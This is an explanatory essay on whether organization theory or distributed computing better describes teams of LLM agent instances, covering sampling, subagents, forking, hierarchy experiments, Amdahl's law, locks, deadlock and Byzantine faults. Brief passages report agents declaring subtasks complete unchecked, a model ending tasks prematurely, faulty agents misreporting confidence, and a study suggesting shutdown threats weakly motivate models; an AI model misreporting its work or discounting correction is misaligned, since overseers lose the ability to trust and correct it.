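# Where human organization analogies fail for copyable, forkable and memoryless model instances

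## What a model instance is and what organization theory assumes about workers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on the text before it. An agent is an LLM that can use tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and act on the results in a loop. Many developers now build teams of agents and often organize them like companies, with one agent planning the work, several carrying it out, and another reviewing it.

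Like every firm, an agent team must split up work, pass along partial results and catch errors before they spread, as Liu (2026) notes in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats management structures designed for people as a reasonable starting point, but warns that they rest on human constraints that agents may not share. Companies developed their methods for employees who take years to train, remember last week and expect to be paid. The workers in an agent team are running copies of a model, and an operator can start or end them at will.

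### Weights, context and sampling

Training an LLM adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, and every copy of a given model version has the same ones. The context is the text that a running copy can currently read: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results its tools have returned. An instance is one running copy with its own context. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the word in this sense. Its *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a subagent, a helper that takes on a side task, as an "isolated Claude instance with its own context window".

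Two instances of one model therefore differ only in their contexts, and one might expect the same prompt to give the same answer. Often it does not. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain why with a toy customer-service agent. The context contains a refund request, and the model must supply the next token (a word or a piece of a word), which in this simplified case is one of four actions. From the weights and the context the model computes a raw score z for each action: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

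p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. At T = 1 the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A separate routine, the decoder, then draws one action at random according to these probabilities. This is called sampling. The chance that two independent instances pick the same action is the sum of the squared probabilities, about 47%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the top probability to 0.869 and the chance of agreement to about 76%.

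The sampled token then joins the context and affects the probabilities of all later tokens. In an agent, this soon leads to different actions, such as when one instance looks up the order and reads what the database returns while the other passes the case to a human. From then on, they are working from different text. Hydari and Iqbal also show that two copies with the same weights, context, decoder and random seed (the starting value of the random-number generator) produce the same output token for token if the arithmetic runs identically. Two instances with the same prompt therefore disagree because of a random draw that the operator could in principle repeat, rather than because of different training and experience, as two employees might.

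In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. That setting makes the decoder always take the most probable token, which should remove chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports an experiment in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

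The cause is rounding. Computers add long lists of numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition changes the last digits, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. When Thinking Machines switched to routines whose results do not depend on the size of the batch, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate test on a smaller model, these routines were slower, taking 42 seconds for a workload that the standard software finished in 26. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these numerical effects hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matter a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists code generation among the tasks where researchers have observed variation at temperature zero.

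### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to find out why a web shop sometimes charges customers twice. The bug is invented, but most of the mechanics come from the tool's documentation, *Create custom subagents*.

The main conversation acts as the orchestrator, which assigns work to other instances and collects the results. It starts three instances to examine the login code, the database code and the payment interface, respectively. Each begins with a fresh context containing instructions for its role, a task message from the orchestrator, the project's standing notes and a snapshot of the repository's status. This context does not include the earlier conversation or the files the orchestrator has already read. Anthropic advises developers to put file paths, error messages and past decisions into the task message, because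 it is the only content the orchestrator itself passes on.

Two of the instances find nothing. Each returns a short report, and the orchestrator discards them. The instance in the database code reads forty files and traces the fault to a repeated payment request that the database treats as new. Two jobs now remain, writing the repair and writing tests for it, and both need those forty files as background. The orchestrator forks the instance, which means that it starts a second one from the same context at this point in the task. One copy writes the repair and the other the tests, and neither needs a briefing. (Claude Code itself forks the main conversation, not a helper's, but the principle is the same.)

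By the time the tests run, the repairing instance has nearly filled its context. It writes a summary, and a successor uses that summary to finish the job, which engineers call a handoff. The successor has the same weights and so the same general skill, but it knows only what the summary says about the forty files. If one of them contained a wrong currency setting and the summary left it out, the successor must find it again.

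Once the task is over, several things remain:

- The weights are exactly as they were. Nothing about the double charge has entered them.
- The files hold the repair and the tests.
- The logs hold a transcript of each helper's work, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default. Until then the orchestrator can resume most kinds of finished helper with their full history, so "discarded" often means something closer to "filed".
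- A memory store may hold notes, if the developer has switched one on. Claude Code can give a helper a directory that survives across conversations, and each new instance starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main file, whichever limit comes first.

The working contexts end. Transcripts keep much of their content for a month, but a new instance does not start with it unless someone provides it. Instances are memoryless in the sense that they keep nothing after the context ends unless someone has written it to an outside store or trained it into the weights.

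Model instances are memoryless by default, but products now partly change this. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents* that developers usually build agents to take a task, act and reset, losing whatever they gathered on the way. Their survey covers the growing class of systems that carry preferences, lists of open tasks, permissions and audit records from one session to the next. These records still differ from an employee's experience, because a new instance must read them before they can have any effect, and any other instance with access can read them equally well.

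### What organization theory takes for granted

Organization theory is the study of how people with limited attention, private interests and different knowledge act together. Its researchers ask, among other things, why firms divide work as they do, how much effort it takes to coordinate the parts, and how an organization retains knowledge after the people who learned it have left.

According to Liu, human organizations rest on motivation, identity, authority, trust, accountability and tacit knowledge (know-how that people cannot fully put into words), while agent teams rely instead on prompts, memory, tools, permissions and automatic checks. An agent reviews work because a role prompt (an instruction to act as someone in a particular job), an output format and a validation rule call for a review, not because it belongs to a profession. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible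 organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) write that a person's incentives depend on the contract, the visibility of the task and the balance of risk and reward, while an agent's depend on the reward function its designers specify. They think organization science is still worth adapting, but they reject the idea that an agent system can simply adopt the structure of the organization it imitates.

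Five premises about workers matter most for the comparison. For each premise, the table gives the property of instances that removes or alters it and one finding about human organizations that depends on it. Most of the findings come from research that Liu and Xian and colleagues review.

| Premise about human workers | What differs for instances | A finding that rests on the premise |
|---|---|---|
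| They are costly to duplicate | An operator can start another copy for the price of running it | Growing firms lose efficiency partly because they cannot replicate good managers |
| They err partly independently | Copies share their weights, and with them many of their errors | Groups whose members differ can judge better than their members do alone |
| They persist and learn | Work leaves the weights unchanged, and the context ends with the task | Organizations keep experience in routines, which their members repeat and adjust |
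| They hold private know-how | All copies start with the same trained abilities and differ only in their contexts | Knowledge often needs translation when it passes from one group to another |
| They care about pay and reputation | An instance earns no wage and has no later career | Contract terms and the visibility of results affect how people work |

None of these premises is strictly true of people. Colleagues who trained at the same school share blind spots, and a temporary worker may leave on Friday and take everything they learned on the job with them. So for some rows the difference is one of degree, though it is large, since no firm has ever employed a thousand exact copies of one person. Xian and colleagues describe a case that goes further, in which an operator can keep adding agents that all share one long-term memory. They find no exact equivalent in human organizations.

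### Three ways an analogy can fail

The simplest way an analogy fails is that its premise is false for model instances. Firms cannot copy a good manager, and much advice about growth follows from that scarcity, such as reserving the best managers for the most important decisions. But if one orchestrator agent works well, the operator can run fifty copies of it, so the advice loses its basis.

A premise that is false of an instance can still be true of the model version. No instance learns anything lasting from the double charge, but a developer can train the next version on records of such tasks, and every instance of that version then starts with the lesson. Reputation may work similarly. Users of Claude Code can choose a helper's model by its version name, so a version with a poor record would lose users long after the instance at fault has ended.

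Which level counts as "the worker" may depend on training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on different accounts of what they are, then tested whether they judged an identical deployment to be themselves. Models trained to equate themselves with their weights did so in 70% of responses, compared with 80% for models trained to equate themselves with their goal, 83% with their preferences, and 0% with the single instance. Because the experimenters trained in these answers, the results are weak evidence about models without such training, but they suggest that a developer can shift the level. The models with a copyable self also treated any one instance as dispensable, so a threat to shut down one instance, the nearest thing to dismissal, might be a weak incentive for them.

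Other findings still hold for model instances, but not for the usual reason. Programmers divide large programs into modules that hide their inner workings from one another. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, trace this practice to the limits of human working memory, which the psychologist George Miller put at about seven items in 1956. An LLM can take in far more text at once, and they argue that hiding parts of a program from an instance with no memory of the project only deprives it of context. But they also grant that modules limit unintended interactions, make verification easier and let the parts change separately. Those benefits do not depend on who writes the code, so modules would remain good advice for agents, though their size would be limited by what a test can check rather than by what a programmer can keep in mind.

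A finding can also rest on several reasons, some of which may hold for model instances when others don't. Xian and colleagues explain the inefficiency of large firms by the scarcity of good managers and the growing number of communication paths. Ten workers form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, whether they are people or instances. Copying removes the shortage of managers but doesn't change how the number of pairs grows. Because instances are so easy to add, an agent team may run into the communication problem sooner than a firm would.

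## The case that organization theory carries over

Herbert Simon based his theory of organizations on what he called bounded rationality, the idea that people try to act rationally but can attend to only a few things at once, know only part of what matters and cannot work through every option. In his account, an organization compensates for these limits by giving each member a manageable piece of a problem, along with goals, rules and information that settle the rest of the problem for them.

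Nothing in that argument requires the worker to be human. Applied to agent teams, it runs as follows:

1. A worker can take in and process only so much at a time. An instance has a finite context and a finite budget of computation.
2. Some problems exceed that limit, so several workers must share them.
3. The parts of a problem depend on one another, so the workers must exchange information, and every message uses up some of the same limited capacity.
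4. Arrangements that achieve the same result with less communication leave more capacity for the work. Managers, specialist roles and standard procedures are arrangements of this kind.
5. A team of instances with a large enough problem should therefore benefit from them too.

The list does not include wages, careers or loyalty, so it does not matter here that instances lack them. *Managing the Machine*, an undated set of slides by Tambe, Gao and colleagues, similarly argues that organization theory exists to deal with human limitations and that LLMs have comparable ones: they reason inconsistently, show biases and "forget". The slides quote the makers of LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, who warn that a single supervisor with too many agents makes poor decisions and struggles to manage its context. Their remedy is to split the agents into teams, each with its own supervisor.

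The cost of communication can be put into a formula. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive (CEO) agent that can hire up to eight specialists. In their simple cost model, each communication channel takes up a fraction c of an agent's time. If all n agents talk to each other, every agent has n − 1 channels, and the share of time that goes to coordination is

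u = c(n − 1)

A reporting tree has only n − 1 channels in total. Each one occupies the two agents at its ends, so the average share is

u = 2c(n − 1)/n

which stays below 2c however large the team becomes. In the trained teams, coordination took 12% of working time with two agents and 30% with nine. If the two-agent figure sets c, the formulas predict 96% for nine agents who all talk to each other and 21% for a tree. The real teams were much closer to the tree.

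So communication does seem to limit teams of instances much as it limits firms. Simon's argument gives a good reason to expect these teams to have some structure that saves communication, but much less reason to expect managers and specialist roles. A shared file or a fixed program that hands out tasks also saves messages, and neither looks much like a company. Teams of instances may also need structure later than teams of people do, because an instance can read forty files in one session and an operator can sometimes buy a longer context.

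### Job titles as software

In 2023, two early systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, organized LLM instances as a software firm. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe both as binding roles to a fixed company pipeline. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, use MetaGPT as their example of a workflow based on standard operating procedures, which are companies' step-by-step instructions for recurring tasks.

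As a simplified example of such a pipeline, suppose the web shop with the double charges now wants to sell gift vouchers. An instance prompted as a product manager turns the request into a requirements document, which states that customers can buy vouchers for fixed amounts and that each voucher expires after a year. An architect instance reads the document and adds a design that specifies which files the program needs and what data it must store, including an expiry date. An engineer instance writes code to that design, and a tester instance checks the code against the requirements.

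Each instance reads a few pages instead of everything that came before, which is Simon's remedy for limited attention. The format also helps coordinate the work. The architect does not have to ask what the product manager decided about expiry, because the procedure requires the requirements document to cover it.

The design also inherits a familiar weakness. If the product manager omits whose time zone decides when a voucher expires, the architect and the engineer work around the gap, and the tester passes the code because it is checked against the same document. The job titles matter little in this example, since a developer could rename the architect "step two" and keep the same documents, order and checks.

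Researchers still design some agent systems like companies. *OrgAgent* (2026) divides its agents into governance, execution and compliance layers, and draws on the management scholar Henry Mintzberg to describe organizational structure.

### What happens when researchers vary the structure

Chen and colleagues built a system that separates three things most agent frameworks mix together: who is on the team, how the members coordinate, and which algorithm combines their answers. Each agent takes one of nine team roles from Meredith Belbin's work on management teams. The agents coordinate through one of five mechanisms that Mintzberg identified, such as orders from a supervisor or standardized outputs. A tag marks at most one agent as accountable for the result, as in the charts companies use to record who answers for what.

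This let them give the tag to the Chair, the Critic or nobody without changing the rest of the team. When the agents voted or debated, the program never read the tag, and average scores on a set of math problems differed by no more than 0.04. In another algorithm, Blender, the accountable agent writes the final answer, and moving the tag from the Chair to the Critic raised the average score on a question-answering test from 0.34 to 0.42.

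That is weak evidence for the size of the effect, because each test used ten questions and a control algorithm whose final writer never changed showed differences about as large. Blender differed in that its gap had the same sign in all three repeats. The gap arose because the Chair and the Critic ran on different models, so moving the tag changed which model wrote the answer. With different models, the other placement could be better.

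A company that makes someone accountable hopes to change how that person behaves. In this experiment, accountability only changed who did the work. If every role had run on the same model, moving the accountability tag would have changed even less, because the Chair and the Critic would have differed only in their contexts.

Tambe and colleagues tested a prediction taken more directly from organization theory, that hierarchy helps with complex tasks and hurts creative ones. In their flat teams any member could declare a consensus, while in the hierarchical teams only the leader could. The prompts differed only slightly, with leaders told to "Facilitate discussion" and members to "Collaborate and share ideas". On LiveBench, a set of 18 objectively scored tasks, the results matched the prediction, and diverse teams did best on both kinds of task. Flat teams were also better at judging the commercial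 potential of scientific discoveries. But the slides give no effect sizes, and the models they list include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the findings may not hold for current models.

Xian and colleagues, who want to adapt human structures rather than copy them, offer a more cautious version of the programme. They call an organizational principle constructive only if it improves average performance over a baseline:

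E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

Here S is the agent system, R the performance measure, H the principle under test and H₀ the baseline, and the average runs over a set of tasks. Under this definition, a finding about firms is only a hypothesis about agents until someone tests it on them.

Their medical example shows why the test is necessary. Designers can divide a diagnostic system by specialty, as a hospital does, or by the steps of the diagnosis. Dividing by specialty makes it easier to pick the right expert and to let experts debate, while dividing by step makes it easier to trace faults and enforce rules. Managers would recognize this choice, but Xian and colleagues point out that standard theories of organization design do not account for agents that fail to keep to their roles consistently over a long exchange.

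### When agents form their own hierarchy

In all of these systems, a designer chose the structure. A hierarchy that instances formed without anyone asking for it would be stronger evidence that organization theory carries over. The primary source for such a case is Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026.

Zarov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave a team of a hundred agents only messaging tools. On tasks that required formalizing mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, about a dozen helpers became sub-leads between the lead and the other agents. On a knowledge-base task, agents running the same model did not form this middle layer.

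One explanation is functional. The parts of a formal proof depend on each other, so a single lead might get more messages from 99 helpers than it could handle, whereas people can often write entries in a knowledge base separately. The other explanation is that LLMs may simply be imitating the human text they learned from, which is full of team leads and managers.

The model produced sub-leads on only one of the two tasks, so it was not simply copying the company form out of habit. It could still have been imitating people selectively, by matching each task to its usual human arrangement, because human text describes large proof projects as having coordinators and describes wikis as running without managers. The fact that the hierarchy formed spontaneously also does not show that the sub-leads improved the result. Showing that would require a comparison with a team that had to stay flat.

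Other studies find that structure follows the task. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), the messaging networks of coding agents settled into opposite shapes on two tasks. In 12 of 20 runs with sixteen agents, no agent messaged another individually; they coordinated through files and messages to the whole team. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that self-organizing teams went from one layer to only two as they grew from 4 to 64 agents. These teams kept inventing new roles, with about 5,000 different role names at both 8 and 64 agents, so they seem to have divided labor without permanent positions.

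The best evidence for a functional need comes from the training of Avalon-M1, because the reward depended on what the team achieved before a deadline and not on how it was organized. In software-building tasks, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11% during training. The other specialists read the lead's record of work 15 times as often as a peer's.

However, Avalon-M1's leads mostly built things, whereas managers in a 1993 model by the economist Roy Radner condense their subordinates' reports and pass the result upward. The leads spent 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists, and the CEO followed progress by reading the lead's record. Every agent in this system can read every other agent's full working record, so agents can follow each other's work more closely than most managers in a human firm could. This makes a separate layer of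 summaries less necessary.

Even here, imitation may play a part. Zarov and colleagues imposed the CEO role and acknowledge that human text may have shaped the roles that emerged. Training could have strengthened the habits the model already had that earned reward. In that case, the idea of a lead engineer would have come from human text and spread because it was rewarded.

Hierarchy does not always improve a team's results. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared teams with and without an authority link on the same items, and the teams without the link had the higher final score in 28 of 43 pairs.

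### Roles that help the people in charge

People still have to give an agent team its instructions, check its work and answer for its mistakes. Tambe and colleagues argue that describing a system in organizational terms makes it more transparent and intuitive to these people. This argument could hold even if roles did not help the agents themselves. If the voucher system's "tester" never ran, a manager knows roughly what went unchecked without reading the logs.

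Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends clear roles for people and agents who work in the same threads. Without them, it warns, people end up running private fleets of agents and duplicating each other's work. In its example, one shared agent tracks business metrics for everyone, so they all see the same numbers. This is a vendor's practical advice rather than a controlled test, but the problem it describes is among people, so organization theory applies to it directly.

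Familiar titles can also mislead. An org chart of the voting and debate teams in Chen and colleagues' study would have shown one agent as accountable, but that label changed nothing, so an investigator who trusted the chart would have started in the wrong place. Tambe and colleagues measured how well the teams answered but did not test whether job titles helped anyone supervise them.

Developers can also make a system easy to inspect without job titles. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a shift toward workflows in which the developer specifies the possible states, the permitted moves between them, checkpoints and the places where a person must approve. An inspector can then see which step failed and what the program could have done next. In the voucher system, a rule would keep code from going live until the tests pass and a person has approved it, whatever the job title of the instance that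 wrote it.

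## The case for treating instances as computer processes

Fixed states, permitted moves and checkpoints are standard tools of distributed computing, the branch of computer science concerned with multiple machines working on one job. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that distributed computing gives designers of agent teams a firmer basis than trial and error or analogies with human organizations.

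A process is a running copy of a program. Like an instance, it starts from a stored file, works on the input it receives and ends when the operator stops it. In a distributed system, processes on separate machines, called nodes, cooperate by sending each other messages. Mieczkowski and colleagues list four properties that these systems share with agent teams:

- Independence: an instance works from its own context, as a node works from its own memory, and neither can see the whole job.
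- Communication: both have to exchange messages to divide the work and combine the results.
- Concurrency: several of them work at the same time, so one may act on information that another has just changed.
- Fallibility: nodes crash or return corrupted data, while instances stall or make things up.

The comparison avoids several of the human premises that fail for instances, and it makes predictions that researchers can check with numbers.

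### How much extra workers can help

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that even if many processors cut the parallel part of a program to almost no time, the sequential part would still hold it up, as *Integrating Amdahl-like Laws and Divisible Load Theory* (2019) recounts. Amdahl's law puts this into a formula:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and s is the number of workers. S is the speedup, the time one worker needs divided by the time the team needs.

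Suppose a job takes one worker 100 minutes and half of it can run in parallel. Five workers still need 50 minutes for the serial half, plus 10 for the parallel half, so they finish in 60 minutes, about 1.7 times as fast.

| Parallel share p | Speedup with five workers | Limit with unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula leaves out coordination overhead and assumes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. If a five-worker team spends half its running time working in parallel, it does three times as much work in that time as one worker would. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both ideas to people who work with AI. In its model, the serial part is the human thinking that new problems require, so extra agents let a person handle more routine problems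 but do not speed up work on new ones.

A designer can sometimes change how much of a task can be done in parallel. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 Claude instances wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. While many separate tests were failing, each instance could pick a different one. When they then tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they effectively had a single task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

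Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and gave the new compiler only a random selection. Different instances then found different bugs and could work in parallel again. A manager agent would not have helped unless it had found a similar way to divide the problem.

### Assigned work and self-chosen work

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested these ideas on teams of one to five instances. All instances in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had twenty coding subtasks, each a small function for a math library, a sales analysis or a drawing tool. In the highly parallel version, eighteen of the functions were independent. The mixed version had a chain of ten functions in which each depended on the one before, and the highly serial version had a chain of sixteen. The researchers ran every combination five times.

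In the first experiment, a program assigned all the subtasks in advance. Speedup followed the order that Amdahl's law predicts, with the largest gains on the parallel tasks and almost none on the serial ones. On the parallel tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the speedup the law predicts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short.

Mieczkowski and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound, but it is a little too low for these tasks. Amdahl's law assumes that all other agents wait during the serial part, but in these tasks one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote the independent functions. If all functions took equally long, five agents could finish the mixed set in the time of ten functions instead of twenty, a speedup of 2 rather than 1.7. On the parallel set, five agents could reach a speedup of 5 rather than 3.6, so the published comparison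 understates how much speed the teams lost to other causes.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and negotiated with each other. Their median speedup was 0.88, compared with 1.36 for preassigned teams, so the typical self-organizing team was slower than a single agent. The median number of test failures during the work was 19, compared with 4 for preassigned teams.

Many of the failures came from consistency conflicts, which arise when workers act on different versions of shared information. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced files a teammate had written, or started a function before the one it relied on had been written. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to use two decimal places and another planned to use three.

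Self-organizing teams also sent more messages and spent more rounds without finishing anything. Their token use, which determines what an operator pays, grew with team size, but their speedup did not. Preassigned teams also wasted tokens on serial tasks, where there was little work to divide. They used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and were only 1.13 times as fast. In one Gemini run, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and many came from an idle agent congratulating a teammate. Unlike an idle computer process, which costs very little, an idle instance costs money every time the program requests a reply from it.

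Self-organizing teams lost less time to stragglers, workers that take unusually long and hold up the rest. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared the slowest agent in each round with the average of the others and found a median gap of 2.64 seconds in teams with preassigned work and 1.42 seconds in self-organizing ones, where a faster agent could pick up unfinished work. This saving was far too small to make up for the time lost to conflicts.

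Distributed systems such as MapReduce, which splits large data jobs across many machines, handle a slow task by starting a second copy and accepting whichever copy finishes first. This works when both copies compute the same result, but two model instances given the same task may return different answers, and the faster one is not necessarily right.

The design of the experiments limits what they can show about coordination in general. Mieczkowski and colleagues call the preassigned teams "centralized", but no agent managed them. A program that already knew every dependency divided up the work, so the result shows the value of a good plan but doesn't show that an instance in charge could produce one. Agents also reported their own subtasks as complete, and the system did not check whether the tests had passed.

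The researchers also excluded runs that exceeded the round limit and repeated them up to twice. Only self-organizing teams needed retries, 91 in all, 60 of them with GPT-5.2. Excluding the slow runs probably made self-organization look better than it was.

### Tools that an org chart lacks

Distributed computing has specific methods for handling two workers that change the same file, or a worker that disappears halfway through a payment, and some agent systems already use them. An org chart shows who reports to whom, but it doesn't specify what happens in either case.

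The simplest coordination method is a lock, a marker that reserves something for one worker. Carlini's instances reserved a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two tried to reserve the same task, the version-control software, which tracks changes to the code, forced the second to choose another. The instances had no orchestrator and no other way to communicate, but they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux, for just under $20,000.

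Locks worked less well for Lin, whose *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at the programming-tool company Cursor. Agents held locks too long, failed to release them or changed the shared file without one, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Lin replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, which lets any agent read the file but rejects an agent's change if the file has changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust because it did not depend on agents releasing locks.

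Another common remedy for forgotten locks is a lease, a reservation that expires by itself. Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, proposes leases for an agent's permissions, so that its access to files and tools ends when the task finishes, time runs out or the agent stops responding. Zhu has built a prototype and tested it on small samples, but not yet at scale.

Reserving shared things can also lead to deadlock, in which each worker holds something another needs and none can continue. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) studied this with the dining philosophers, a puzzle the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat.

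When five instances of the same model acted at the same time without exchanging messages, they deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose moves at random deadlocked in 13%. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) later found rates of 87% to 90% for a small open model, Qwen3-14B, and below 54% for four closed models.

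Copies are prone to deadlock because they tend to make the same move at the same time. The classical remedy is to give them different rules. In the dining philosophers problem, Hasan and BusiReddyGari told agents in even-numbered seats to take the right fork first and those in odd-numbered seats to take the left. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, deadlock fell from 90% to zero in 20 runs. Three rounds of discussion before each move had the same effect, but one round made almost no difference. Job titles would help here only if they specified which fork each agent should take first.

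The double charge in the web shop is a typical example of an operation that is not safe to retry. When a payment request gets no reply, the sender cannot tell whether the request or the reply was lost. It tries again, and if the first request went through, the customer pays twice. Engineers prevent this by attaching a unique number to each payment, so that the database can recognize the second request and return the first result instead of charging again. They call an operation idempotent if doing it many times has the same effect as doing it once.

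Safe retries matter even more in an agent team, because a replacement instance may have no record that its predecessor already paid. It may also word the request differently, which makes the duplicate harder to spot. The surrounding program should therefore create and store the payment number, rather than leave this to the model.

After a failure, a computer process can resume from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of its state. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a setup in which the agent and the code it executed ran in the same container (an isolated software environment), so a container crash ended the whole run. Anthropic's newer service logs every model call, tool call and result, and can use the log to reconstruct a run at any point. It has to reuse the recorded answers because calling the model again might produce different ones. Zhu adds that a log cannot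 restore files it only refers to, so an operator has to back those up separately.

With locks, safe retries and checkpoints, an operator can treat any worker as replaceable. Carlini's program ran nearly 2,000 sessions and started each one in a fresh container. Every new instance therefore spent considerable time getting oriented in the project, and Carlini told the instances to keep detailed progress notes for their successors. A firm that replaced its whole staff after every task would probably collapse, but periodic fresh starts helped Lin's agents, which lost track of the goal when they ran for too long.

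### Wrong answers that arrive on time

Instances are less dependable than the nodes in process theory, which are assumed to follow their protocol until they fail. In the three-round discussions, Gemini agents that announced their next move carried it out 76% of the time. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also let philosophers act one at a time, which eliminated deadlock for three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs because its agents kept choosing to wait until time ran out. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks too early as its context filled up, which a conventional program would do only if someone had written it that way.

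Agents' messages are also less exact than those between programs, which exchange data in formats with defined meanings. Agents write ordinary sentences that the recipient has to interpret. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and that an instance's failures can be errors in the meaning of what it writes. They think such mismatches are useful because they show where the field needs new theory.

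The more serious mismatch is that crash-tolerance methods treat a node as failed only when it stops replying. A timer then runs out and another node takes over. But suppose the instance repairing the web shop reports that all prices are in euros when some are in dollars. The report arrives on time and in the right format, so no timer runs out and no retry starts. A checkpoint made afterwards will preserve the mistake and pass it on to every instance that resumes from it. Only a check of the content can catch this, which is why Carlini spent most of the effort on tests and concluded that the verifier must be nearly perfect.

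Distributed computing has methods for handling nodes that send wrong or contradictory messages. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the Byzantine generals problem, in which generals must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. A system that still works when some of its nodes send such messages is called Byzantine fault tolerant.

Such systems need to limit the number of faulty nodes, and a short argument explains why. Suppose there are n nodes, of which up to f may be faulty. The faulty ones may never reply, so a node must be able to decide after hearing from n − f. Two nodes may hear from different groups of that size, and these groups overlap in at least n − 2f members. To rule out contradictory decisions, the overlap must contain at least one honest node, so it must be larger than f. This gives

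n > 3f

Sixteen nodes can therefore tolerate at most five faulty ones. Engineers try to stay within this limit by making faults independent, for example by using different hardware or separately written software. But sixteen copies of one model share the same weights, so a question that misleads one may mislead them all.

Even within the limit, the guarantee is only that honest nodes will agree, not that they will be correct. In this theory, a node is honest if it follows the protocol, so an instance can be honest and still vote for the wrong currency.

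*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports strong performance from agent teams with 85.7% of agents faulty (six in seven), well beyond the classical limit of one third. Its method gives more weight to answers with higher confidence, so one confident and correct agent can outweigh several doubtful ones. The result comes from experiments with particular faults, whereas the classical limit covers every possible fault. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that the method assumes faulty agents will report their confidence honestly. It has the receiving agent estimate confidence instead, so a faulty agent can't gain weight by misreporting its own. But a receiver running the same model as the sender may find the same wrong answer convincing.

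### Results that both views predict

Organization theory would also have predicted most of what Mieczkowski and colleagues found. Their paper opens with Frederick Brooks's observation about human programmers that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The rising number of communication paths appears in both fields, and managers already know that people who choose their own tasks may duplicate each other's work.

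Amdahl's law applies to people as well. Mieczkowski, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Many Hands Don't Always Make Light Work*, asked 286 people how acceptable it was for a dinner guest to stay seated while the others washed dishes or prepared a salad. Participants were more forgiving when the group was large or there was little to do, and their ratings broadly resembled a model based on the law. The study measured opinions rather than speed, but the law's logic is the same for people and machines, since a fifth dishwasher of either kind saves no time if there are only two sinks.

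The same approach can even be used to decide when a team should have specialists, which is normally a question for organization theory. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents (not LLMs) to make soup in a simulated kitchen. Their model predicts that each agent should make whole soups when pots and space are plentiful, and that the agents should divide the steps when a single pot or a narrow passage slows them down. The agents' behavior largely matched this in a controlled experiment, but in more complex kitchens they tended to specialize even where the model favored generalists.

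So the experiments support conclusions about tasks more than about the workers doing them. They give a designer good reason to map a task's dependencies before adding instances, but little reason to choose between describing those instances as processes and describing them as members of a firm.

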